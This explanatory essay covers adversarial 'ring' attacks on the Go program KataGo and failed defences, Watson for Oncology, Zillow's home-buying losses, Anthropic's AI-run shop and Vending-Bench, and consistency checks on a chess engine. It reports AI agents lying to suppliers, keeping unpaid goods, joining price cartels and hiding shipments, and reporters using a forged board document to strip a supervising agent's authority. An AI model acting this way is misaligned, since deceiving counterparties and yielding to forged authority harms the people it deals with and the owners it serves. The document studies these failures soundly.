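The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The attacker's win rate fell only slowly as KataGo searched more. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers estimate that training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

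The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 97.3% against KataGo should be rated about 620 points above it, and amateurs who beat that player should be rated higher still. Yet KataGo normally beats amateurs, which completes a cycle that ratings cannot represent. Some theorists had expected such cycles to fade as players of games like Go became more skilled, with stronger players beating weaker ones more reliably.

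The attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, whereas a person who understood the attack could adapt it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. *Human games*, the researchers' collection of these matches, records that he won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server and 6 of 9 against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He even won after giving the KataGo bot a nine-stone head start, whereas Shin had asked to receive two stones. Other players have since used the trick against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

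### Three attempts at a defence

Go should be a favourable setting for fixing such a flaw, because the attacker can only place stones or pass, both sides know the rules, and a human who has seen the trick can explain to a beginner how to counter it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each one.

Wu had begun one of these defences in December 2022. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks never lost to the original attacker. But further training against a defended network, using 8% as much computing as the defence had used, raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92% with only a slight variant of the old attack.

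A different attacker, which didn't use a ring, led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. Wu added examples of this "gift attack" and of the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. The gift attacker's success rate fell from 91% to 0%, and the ring attacker's fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which beat the retrained network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

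For their second defence, the researchers alternated defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest ordinary self-play, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The defended program learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games when it used enough search. The last attacker, trained after the final round of defence, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so extra search protected KataGo well against that attacker.

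The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and passes it outward layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. A transformer lets every point on the board draw directly on every other point. The researchers trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch, and it won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. A retuned ring attacker beat it in 78% of games at twice that many visits.

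| Version of KataGo or rival design | Attacker | Visits by the defender | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on known attacks, May 2024 | Retuned ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
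| Same | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Freshly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retuned ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The top row gives 10% instead of the earlier 14% because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of the computing used to train KataGo. All the shares include whatever the attacker inherited from earlier attackers, so they can overstate how much computing a new attack takes. Retuning the ring attacker against the May 2024 network took 293 days on a single Nvidia V100 processor, or about three days on a hundred of them. That is 0.7% of the computing used to train the network itself. The transformer is an exception, because its attacker had more training in total than the transformer did, and the retuning alone took about 73% as much computing as the transformer's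 training. This result therefore shows that the design was vulnerable, but not that it could be beaten with little computing.

The defences made attacks harder, but the version produced by nine rounds of training lost some of its ordinary strength. The undefended KataGo of 2022 beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. The 42% result is good for the defender only compared with earlier results. An amateur who takes over at the right moment can stop any of these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the group inside the ring.

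### Repairs since 2024

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues presented a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They took openings from 24 of the original attacker's games, each with a ring already forming, and played 720 games from them. The attacker succeeded in 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network read rings better and also played better in general. But they did not retrain the attacker against their network, and retraining had defeated every earlier defence. Their Go networks had also learned from human games, so the experiment does not test whether self-play with the new design would remove the flaw.

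KataGo moved to transformers in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, promises customers fewer misreadings in complicated fights as a result, but makes no claim about rings. Go Magic's interview with the developer, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, includes circular groups among the things the program still struggles with. Nobody appears to have published a test of a newly trained attacker against the newest networks. Shin's wins don't show whether the ring attack still works, because he played for territory and did not rely on the ring. The weakness is therefore smaller than it was in 2022, but it is unknown whether it has gone.

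### Why self-play can leave a gap

Self-play can expose a program's weaknesses, because its opponent has a chance to exploit them. An idealised form of self-play provably approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training stops far short of that, because Go has about 10^172 possible positions and the program meets only a tiny fraction of them.

The opponent in self-play also shares the program's mistakes. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, the copy it plays against does too, and so doesn't spend moves surrounding it. The ring survives, and the network receives another example in which a ring was safe. Having found the flaw in two types of network, Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely cause, for reasons like this one, but they have not shown it directly. Wu's repair fits this explanation. Starting fewer than one training game in a thousand from a ring was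 enough to defeat the original attacker, which suggests that such positions had been very rare in training.

It also helps to explain why the repairs generalised poorly. Rings differ in size, what lies inside them and how much room each side has left. People see these as variations on one idea, but the network seems to have learned them partly case by case, so an attacker needs only one variation that the training missed.

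### Why a good average does not limit the worst case

KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was accurate, and it gave no hint of a 97% failure rate. Suppose that a system is right in a share A of all cases, and that some unusual type of case makes up a share p of the total. Even if every error falls on the unusual type, its accuracy there cannot be lower than

1 − (1 − A) / p,

or zero if this number is negative. With A = 99% and p = 5%, the floor is 80%, so the overall record does offer some assurance. With p = 1% the floor is zero. A system that is right 99% of the time could fail in every case of a type that makes up one in a hundred, and no improvement in the measurement of A would reveal it.

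The formula also assumes that p stays the same. Rings may appear in very few ordinary games, but an opponent who knows how to build one can make p close to 1. The system's overall accuracy is then close to its accuracy on rings.

A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was poor or gave up too soon, as happened during the nine rounds. Three of the attackers did badly against the versions they were trained to beat, but the researchers doubt that those versions were any more robust, because the last attacker beat all of them.

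### When ordinary use is safe enough

People who use KataGo to study Go can reply that ordinary opponents never build these rings, and experience largely supports them. Enthusiasts and professionals used the program for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the flaws before them. The weakness did little harm until someone had a reason to look for it, although it was not entirely secret. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, writing as lightvector, dates its discovery to about 2020 or 2021 and says that other programs he tested shared it.

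The same reply works for a firm when nobody who influences its data gains from the system's errors. Customers do not choose their addresses to make a delivery-planning system fail, so its average performance on last year's rounds is a reasonable guide to next year's if the rounds stay similar. The firm still has to watch for changes that bring in unusual cases by accident, such as a new depot or a closed bridge. Errors can occur without an adversary, and consistency tests on a chess engine have exposed some in positions that no opponent had set up.

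The reply is much weaker where customers, suppliers or fraudsters profit from a mistake. Some of them need no skill, like house sellers who accept offers that are too high. Others will search for mistakes to exploit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's system screens a million payments a month and always approves one unusual type of fraudulent payment, which occurs ten times a month by chance. If each payment is $500, the bank loses $5,000 a month. If a gang discovers the pattern and sends 5,000 such payments, the bank loses another $2.5 million, although the system's overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

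The Go experiments also suggest that finding an attack depends heavily on access to the system. The attackers trained on an enormous number of games against a copy of the program. A bank can slow this search by limiting how often a customer may try again and by looking for strings of similar attempts, but someone could still develop an attack on a public system and carry it over, as Pelrine did with Leela Zero. A fixed system is also at a disadvantage because attackers can keep training against it. In the nine-round experiment, each side could beat the other's earlier versions, so success went largely to whichever had trained more recently.

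Human supervision could help more here than the gap in skill suggests, since an amateur can see that the ring is in danger. But somebody has to tell the amateur when to look, because KataGo's confidence is not a reliable warning. A bank could ask its staff to describe patterns that the system must never approve, and add a separate rule to block each one, like the rule that ended the passing trick. It could also pay testers to attack the system. They would need to start again after each repair, because a program that beats all the old attacks may still lose to a new one.

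## From tests to paid work: Watson, Zillow and Anthropic's shop

KataGo's attackers beat it at the game it was built to play. Companies often go further and treat a system's good result on one task as a reason to pay for its use on another. The new task may have a different objective, poorer inputs, or counterparties (the customers, sellers and suppliers on the other side of a deal) who gain from the system's mistakes. The company may also get feedback only after it has spent the money. IBM, Zillow and Anthropic each went from an encouraging test to real customers, and each faced a different combination of these changes.

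### What Watson's quiz win measured

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players ever on the American television quiz Jeopardy!, with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. The first player to press the buzzer may name what the clue describes. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it.

Watson received each clue as text. It searched a stored library of reference works and news articles, generated many candidate answers, and scored the evidence for each with more than a hundred techniques. A statistical model trained on old clues turned those scores into a probability that each answer was right. If that probability is p and the clue is worth V dollars, the average gain from answering is pV − (1 − p)V, or (2p − 1)V. Ignoring the opponents, a player should answer whenever p is above 50%.

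Watson's most famous mistake shows why the probability was useful. Asked for a US city whose two airports are named after a Second World War hero and a battle, it answered Toronto instead of Chicago. Watson had given Toronto a probability of about 14%. It would not have answered an ordinary clue with a probability that low, but every player must answer the final clue.

The quiz measured how quickly and accurately Watson could give answers that reference books agree on. IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers in a sample of clues were titles of Wikipedia articles, and the show's archive supplied thousands of clues with known answers for training. A cancer doctor, by contrast, has to choose a treatment, and good doctors may disagree about which to choose. As with an acquisition, the result comes late and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out.

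### A cancer adviser trained on invented patients

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and sold it to hospitals around the world. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program labeled possible treatments as recommended, for consideration, or not recommended, with links to medical literature.

In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM presentations from the previous summer. According to these documents, Sloan Kettering doctors had trained the program on synthetic cases, which described invented patients. There were 635 cases for lung cancer but only 106 for ovarian cancer, the fewest of any type, and only one or two specialists recommended the treatments for each cancer. The presentations also mentioned "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, the program suggested a combination including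 bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against giving it to such patients. Sloan Kettering replied that this recommendation came from a test and did not concern a real patient.

Invented patients have an advantage over old records because doctors can attach the best current treatment to each one, while the treatments in old records may since have been replaced. But the same few doctors then write both the question and the answer. A program that reproduces their answers perfectly has learned their preferences, and its score doesn't measure whether any patient recovered. Andrew Seidman, one of the Sloan Kettering doctors who trained Watson, told STAT in 2017 that they were deliberately building in their own bias because it rested on vast experience. That is a reasonable defence if the customer is a similar American hospital, but a weaker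 one if the hospital is abroad and has different drugs and patients.

IBM responded to the 2018 report by saying that it had used customer feedback and new evidence to improve the product, with 11 software releases in the past year. In August John Kelly, a senior vice-president, wrote that 230 hospitals and health organisations were using IBM's cancer products. This shows that the products had buyers, but it is much harder to establish whether patients did better.

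### Agreement with doctors as a substitute score

Several hospitals measured concordance, the share of cases in which the doctors' choice was among the treatments the program recommended or listed for consideration, which is much faster than waiting for survival figures.

Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, reported 93% concordance between Watson and a board of cancer specialists for 638 cases at Manipal Hospitals in India. Concordance was 73% at first. The board then reviewed the cases of disagreement, without seeing Watson's advice, because some of the board's original decisions dated from 2014 and treatments had changed since. The reason was fair, but the review could only raise the score because the board did not reconsider the cases in which it had agreed with Watson.

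Results elsewhere varied widely. Doctors at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea found about 49% agreement for 656 patients with colon cancer. *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China* (Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reported 96% for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer. Chinese doctors often treat stomach cancer differently from American ones, so the program's advice was not necessarily wrong, but it was of little use there without local training.

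High agreement is also hard to interpret. If the program and the doctors agree in 90 cases out of 100, the program can improve care only in the other ten. Following it helps six more patients than it harms if its choice is better in eight of those ten, but harms six more than it helps if its choice is better in only two. Concordance is 90% in both cases, so a hospital can tell whether the program improves care only by following up the disagreements.

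### The MD Anderson contract

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had its own Watson project, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which was separate from the Sloan Kettering product and began with leukaemia. The hospital abandoned it after spending $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017), which reports on an audit by the University of Texas System. IBM's contract started at $2.4 million for six months and grew to $39.2 million through 12 extensions.

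The auditors criticised how the hospital had bought the system. According to an article on MacSurfer, the hospital had procured most of the agreements, including those with IBM and the consultancy PwC, without a competitive process. A passage quoted in Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson* adds that the project never went through the hospital's established approval process for information technology. The auditors said they were giving no opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities. The audit therefore doesn't show that Watson gave bad medical advice, though critics often cite the $62.1 million as proof that it did. It does show that a buyer can start with a six-month contract, have the chance to stop after looking at the results, and still extend it 12 times.

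MD Anderson also moved to a new electronic records system during the project, and the pilot version worked only with the old one. IBM called the project a success and said the hospital could probably have put the system into use if it had chosen to. Neither organization published results from treating patients that would settle whether IBM was right.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The companies did not disclose the price, but the press reported that it was more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion on acquisitions to build the division. The sale consisted largely of medical databases and imaging software, so the price alone is weak evidence about the cancer adviser.

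### Zillow bids with its own estimates

Zillow, an American property website, publishes the Zestimate, an automated estimate of the value of most US homes. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, repaired them and resold them. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate as its opening offer on some homes.

The estimate had a long public record. In 2021 Zillow gave its median error as about 2% for homes on the market and about 7% for other homes. A median error of 7% means that half the estimates miss the eventual sale price by more than 7%, or $21,000 on a $300,000 house. The error is lower for homes on the market partly because the program can also use the asking price, which the owner and an estate agent have already chosen. Zillow Offers usually had to bid before there was an asking price. But the company inspected houses before it completed a purchase, so the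 median error of its final offers may have been below 7%.

While Zillow only published estimates, it lost no money when one was wrong, and errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. Once it started bidding on homes, owners could accept the bids that were too high and reject those that were too low.

### How an average error of zero becomes a loss on every house

Suppose every house in a town is worth $300,000. A company's offers are $20,000 too high half the time and $20,000 too low half the time, so the average error is zero. If every owner accepted, the company would pay $300,000 on average. But if the owners know what their houses are worth, they accept $320,000 and refuse $280,000. The company then overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys, even though its estimates are as accurate as before. Economists call it adverse selection when the people who accept an offer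 are disproportionately those for whom it is too generous.

Usually some owners don't know the value or are in a hurry. Let s be the share of owners who accept even the low offer. Out of 100 offers the company buys 50 houses at $20,000 too much and 50s houses at $20,000 too little. The average overpayment is

$20,000 × (1 − s) / (1 + s).

The overpayment falls to zero if every owner accepts. If half the owners accept low offers, the company still overpays by about $6,700 a house, which could easily exceed its profit margin.

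The company can protect itself by bidding less. Suppose all the owners know the value but would give up $15,000 for a quick and certain sale, so they accept $285,000 or more. If the company subtracts $35,000 from every estimate, its offers become $285,000 and $245,000. It buys half the houses and gains $15,000 on each before costs. If it then raises its bids back up to its estimates to win more business, it loses $20,000 on each house and buys no more houses, because $280,000 is still too low for the other owners. In practice errors come in many sizes, so higher bids do win more houses, but the additional sellers tend to be those whose houses the company has overvalued.

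### What the losses show

Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close Zillow Offers. In its third-quarter results, it reduced the value of its houses by $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. This was equivalent to about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 houses it bought that quarter. According to its annual report, the home-buying segment lost about $881 million before tax in 2021.

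Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices several months ahead. A Zestimate estimates what a house is worth today, but the company had to predict what it would sell for after repairs. When prices rose faster than expected in the spring, Zillow made more than it had planned. Price growth then slowed, and Zillow lost money on houses it had bought on optimistic forecasts. A shortage of building workers delayed repairs and sales, which made the losses worse.

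The Wall Street Journal put more of the blame on Zillow's management. It reported that Zillow had raised its offers in 2021 to catch up with its larger rival Opendoor and had limited its staff's ability to question the prices. Opendoor's results offer some support for this, since it bought houses in the same national market and still made a gross profit of about $200 million in the quarter in which Zillow wrote down the value of its houses. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 after house prices turned, so Barton was right about the risk, even if Zillow had added to it.

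The third explanation is adverse selection. *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of companies that buy homes online, found that these companies concentrated on newer, similar houses whose value is easy to estimate. The study argues that if the companies bid on houses that are harder to value, they would attract the ones they had overvalued. Growing as rapidly as Zillow was trying to makes it harder to buy only houses that are easy to value.

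These explanations are compatible, and Zillow's filings do not show how much each contributed. A company could estimate each contribution by including the houses it failed to buy, since many of them later sell to somebody else at a recorded price. If the market in the example falls by $15,000 after the offers go out, houses whose owners accepted $320,000 are now worth $285,000, a loss of $35,000. Houses whose owners refused $280,000 are also worth $285,000, or $5,000 more than the company bid. The average of −$35,000 and +$5,000 is −$15,000, the error in the market forecast. Half the difference between them is $20,000, the effect of selection. A company that examined only its own purchases would see just the $35,000 loss and might blame all of it on the market.

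Zillow also expanded faster than results came in. In the third quarter it sold 3,032 houses, fewer than a third of the number it bought, so it was making new purchases before it knew what most of that quarter's houses would sell for.

### A simulated vending machine

Watson and Zillow's estimator each moved from one kind of task to another. For Anthropic's shop, the test was designed to resemble the work. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether a language model could run a vending machine for months in a simulation. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents (models that can take actions through software).

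The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and instructs a second agent, which stands in for the person who fills the machine. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the suppliers' replies. A formula generates sales using each product's reference price, normal level of sales and elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. If a drink sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of 1.5, raising the price by 10% cuts sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans on average, and revenue falls from $20 to $18.70. The formula also adjusts for weather, the day of the week and the variety of products in the machine.

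Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The score was the agent's cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | $907 | $369 |
| Human | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | $335 | $266 |

The human score comes from one person who had never seen the task and played it once, for five hours. Claude's average was 2.6 times as high, but outscoring one beginner does not show that it is superhuman. The worst runs are also hard to compare, because each model's is the lowest of five and the person played only once.

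Claude increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, so the average is a poor guide to what one owner with one machine should expect. In its shortest run, the agent tried to restock the machine before its orders arrived. It announced that the business had closed, then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee was still leaving its account. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when a model's working memory filled up.

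### Claude runs a real shop

In 2025 Anthropic let a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs stocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler. Staff called the agent Claudius.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula turns prices, weather and weekdays into sales | Employees request products and haggle over prices in a chat channel |
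| Products | Items that fit in a vending machine | Almost anything a customer suggests, including cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal |
| Objective | Net worth at the end of the run | Profit, while answering customers all day |
| Repetition | Five independent runs for each model | One continuous business, which later expanded to three cities |

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. The agent found suppliers of unusual products quickly and refused requests for harmful ones, but the shop lost money. A six-pack of a Scottish soft drink costs $15 online, but when a customer offered $100 for one, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold cola for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and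 sold a large batch at a loss.

The simulated customers could buy less when prices rose, but only Anthropic's employees could ask for a discount, and Claudius gave them discount codes and some free goods. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it offered them again. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

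One night in the spring, Claudius also invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing the explanation that somebody had altered it as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not say what had triggered the episode or why it ended, so the recovery gives an owner little assurance about the next one.

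### The second phase

Anthropic changed many things at once for the second phase, as described in its *Project Vend* (2025). It replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. The agent could also collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to research a requested product's price and delivery time before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

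Anthropic regards the required research as one of the most effective changes. It made quotes higher and delivery estimates longer, but more realistic. The company had added a simple check before a decision the agent had been making badly, without having to solve the general problem of an agent that gives in too easily. Because the models, tools and instructions all changed together, the profits don't show how much each contributed. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

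A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. However, Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. An owner who counted only discounts would have thought the supervision was working. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was not a fully independent check. A separate agent for printed clothing and other custom products was more successful, and Anthropic thinks the clear division of work was part of the reason.

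The agents still missed problems that a person with some business experience might have noticed. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Cash welcomed the idea and drafted terms until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

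Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test both versions of the set-up in their newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. According to the Journal, Cash was not a reliable defence, because reporters used a forged document about a board meeting to remove its authority. The newsroom result measures the worst case, since the reporters were trying to make the shop fail, whereas the office profits came from a mixture of testers and ordinary customers. A company planning a public shop would need to estimate how many of its customers would behave like the reporters.

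### Scores in 2026

Andon Labs built some of these experiences into a new test, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries can arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and the score is the final bank balance. The September 2026 results include an assessment of the agents' conduct, which Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes in detail. Some of the misconduct occurred in the Arena, a version in which several agents compete at the same location.

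| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

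Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. Under the instructions, only the bank balance counts, so the score rises if the supplier believes the invented prices and lowers its own. The simulation doesn't penalize the lie, but a real shop could lose the supplier or face a lawsuit.

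An owner who saw only the balances would also have trouble choosing between the top two models. Their scores differ by about $1,090, close to the $1,074 margin that Andon Labs gives for Astra. A simulated year costs $810 in computing fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, which reduces Astra's lead to about $380. The conduct reports are more informative here, and they exist because someone read the agents' emails and reasoning. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation of vending operations at several sites, likewise treats a final balance as a poor explanation of success or failure, and surveys tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions.

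The human baseline has changed as well. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's balance. This figure is calculated from profit per day, and no one has shown that a person would achieve it while dealing with the simulation's suppliers and delays. The original human score of $844 is also a poor baseline, because it came from a beginner in an easier and much shorter game. Nobody has published a fair comparison with a group of experienced shopkeepers, so the scores can be used to compare models with each other but not with human managers.

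### Shops with rent and staff

Andon Labs has meanwhile moved to larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by Luna, an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave Luna $100,000 and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock and decoration and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that humans signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so their livelihoods don't depend on the agent's judgement.

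The shop had lost about $13,000 when Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* described its first results. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report by the local news site SFGATE of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but staff said they would probably explode. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes this from the company's own account. The simulation had given its agents a description of everything that mattered, whereas an agent running a real kitchen has only the information that people think to give it.

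New shops often lose money under human managers too, and the founders never expected this one to make much. Without a similar boutique run by a person, we can't tell from the losses how much worse Luna is than an ordinary manager. The ordering mistakes are easier to interpret because anyone in the kitchen could see them.

The gap between tests and work remains in other jobs too, even with better models. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

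## Leela Chess Zero: finding errors without knowing the right answer

Andon Labs could judge its agents by the money they had left. An overseer who has to accept or reject a five-year sales forecast today has no outcome to check it against, and may be a worse forecaster than the system. The overseer can still catch some errors by looking for forecasts that contradict each other. Suppose a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so the overseer can tell that at least one figure is wrong without knowing how good Argentina is.

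Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn examples like this into a general method. A consistency check compares a system's answers to related questions and exposes an error when the answers cannot all be right. Let f be the system and x₁, …, xₙ the questions. P is a relation between the questions that a person can confirm, and Q is a relation that the true answers must satisfy whenever P holds. The system is consistent if, for all such questions,

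P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

In the football example, P holds because a team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, and Q requires the probability of winning to be no higher than the probability of surviving the group stage. A single counterexample proves that the system has made a mistake. Passing the check does not prove that an answer is right; that requires a different kind of check.

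The size of a violation also sets a lower bound on the error. If two answers should be equal but differ by d, at least one is off by d/2 or more, because the true value can't be closer than d/2 to both.

### An idea from software testing

The method descends from metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, a tester cannot tell whether a route is the shortest. But if every road has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. If the route passes through v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the route's total length. A program with a mistake in one line may well break one of these rules,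 even if its first answer looked plausible.

The dispatcher can run a similar test on a delivery round by entering the same addresses in a different order. If the program returns a shorter round, its first answer was not the best. The dispatcher can tell which answer was at fault by measuring both rounds, whereas it is usually impossible to tell which of two conflicting forecasts or chess evaluations is wrong.

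### Four checks on a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with tree search. It scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). A difference of 0.5 is large, equal to the gap between expecting 75 points from a hundred games and expecting 50.

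The rules of chess supply relations that a beginner can confirm:

- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, making it decides nothing, so the evaluation should stay the same.
- Board transformation: without pawns or castling, direction does not matter, so rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
- Position mirroring: if White and Black swap set-ups and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move faces the same problem as before.
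- Recommended move: if the program plays the move it considers best, its evaluation should change very little.

For the board transformations, the researchers generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces and recorded the largest gap across seven rotations and reflections of each. The other checks used 400,000 positions from master games. The table shows the share of positions where the gap exceeded each size.

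| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), it gave equivalent boards evaluations more than 0.5 apart. In each of these positions, at least one evaluation was off by more than 0.25. Such errors can lose games. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

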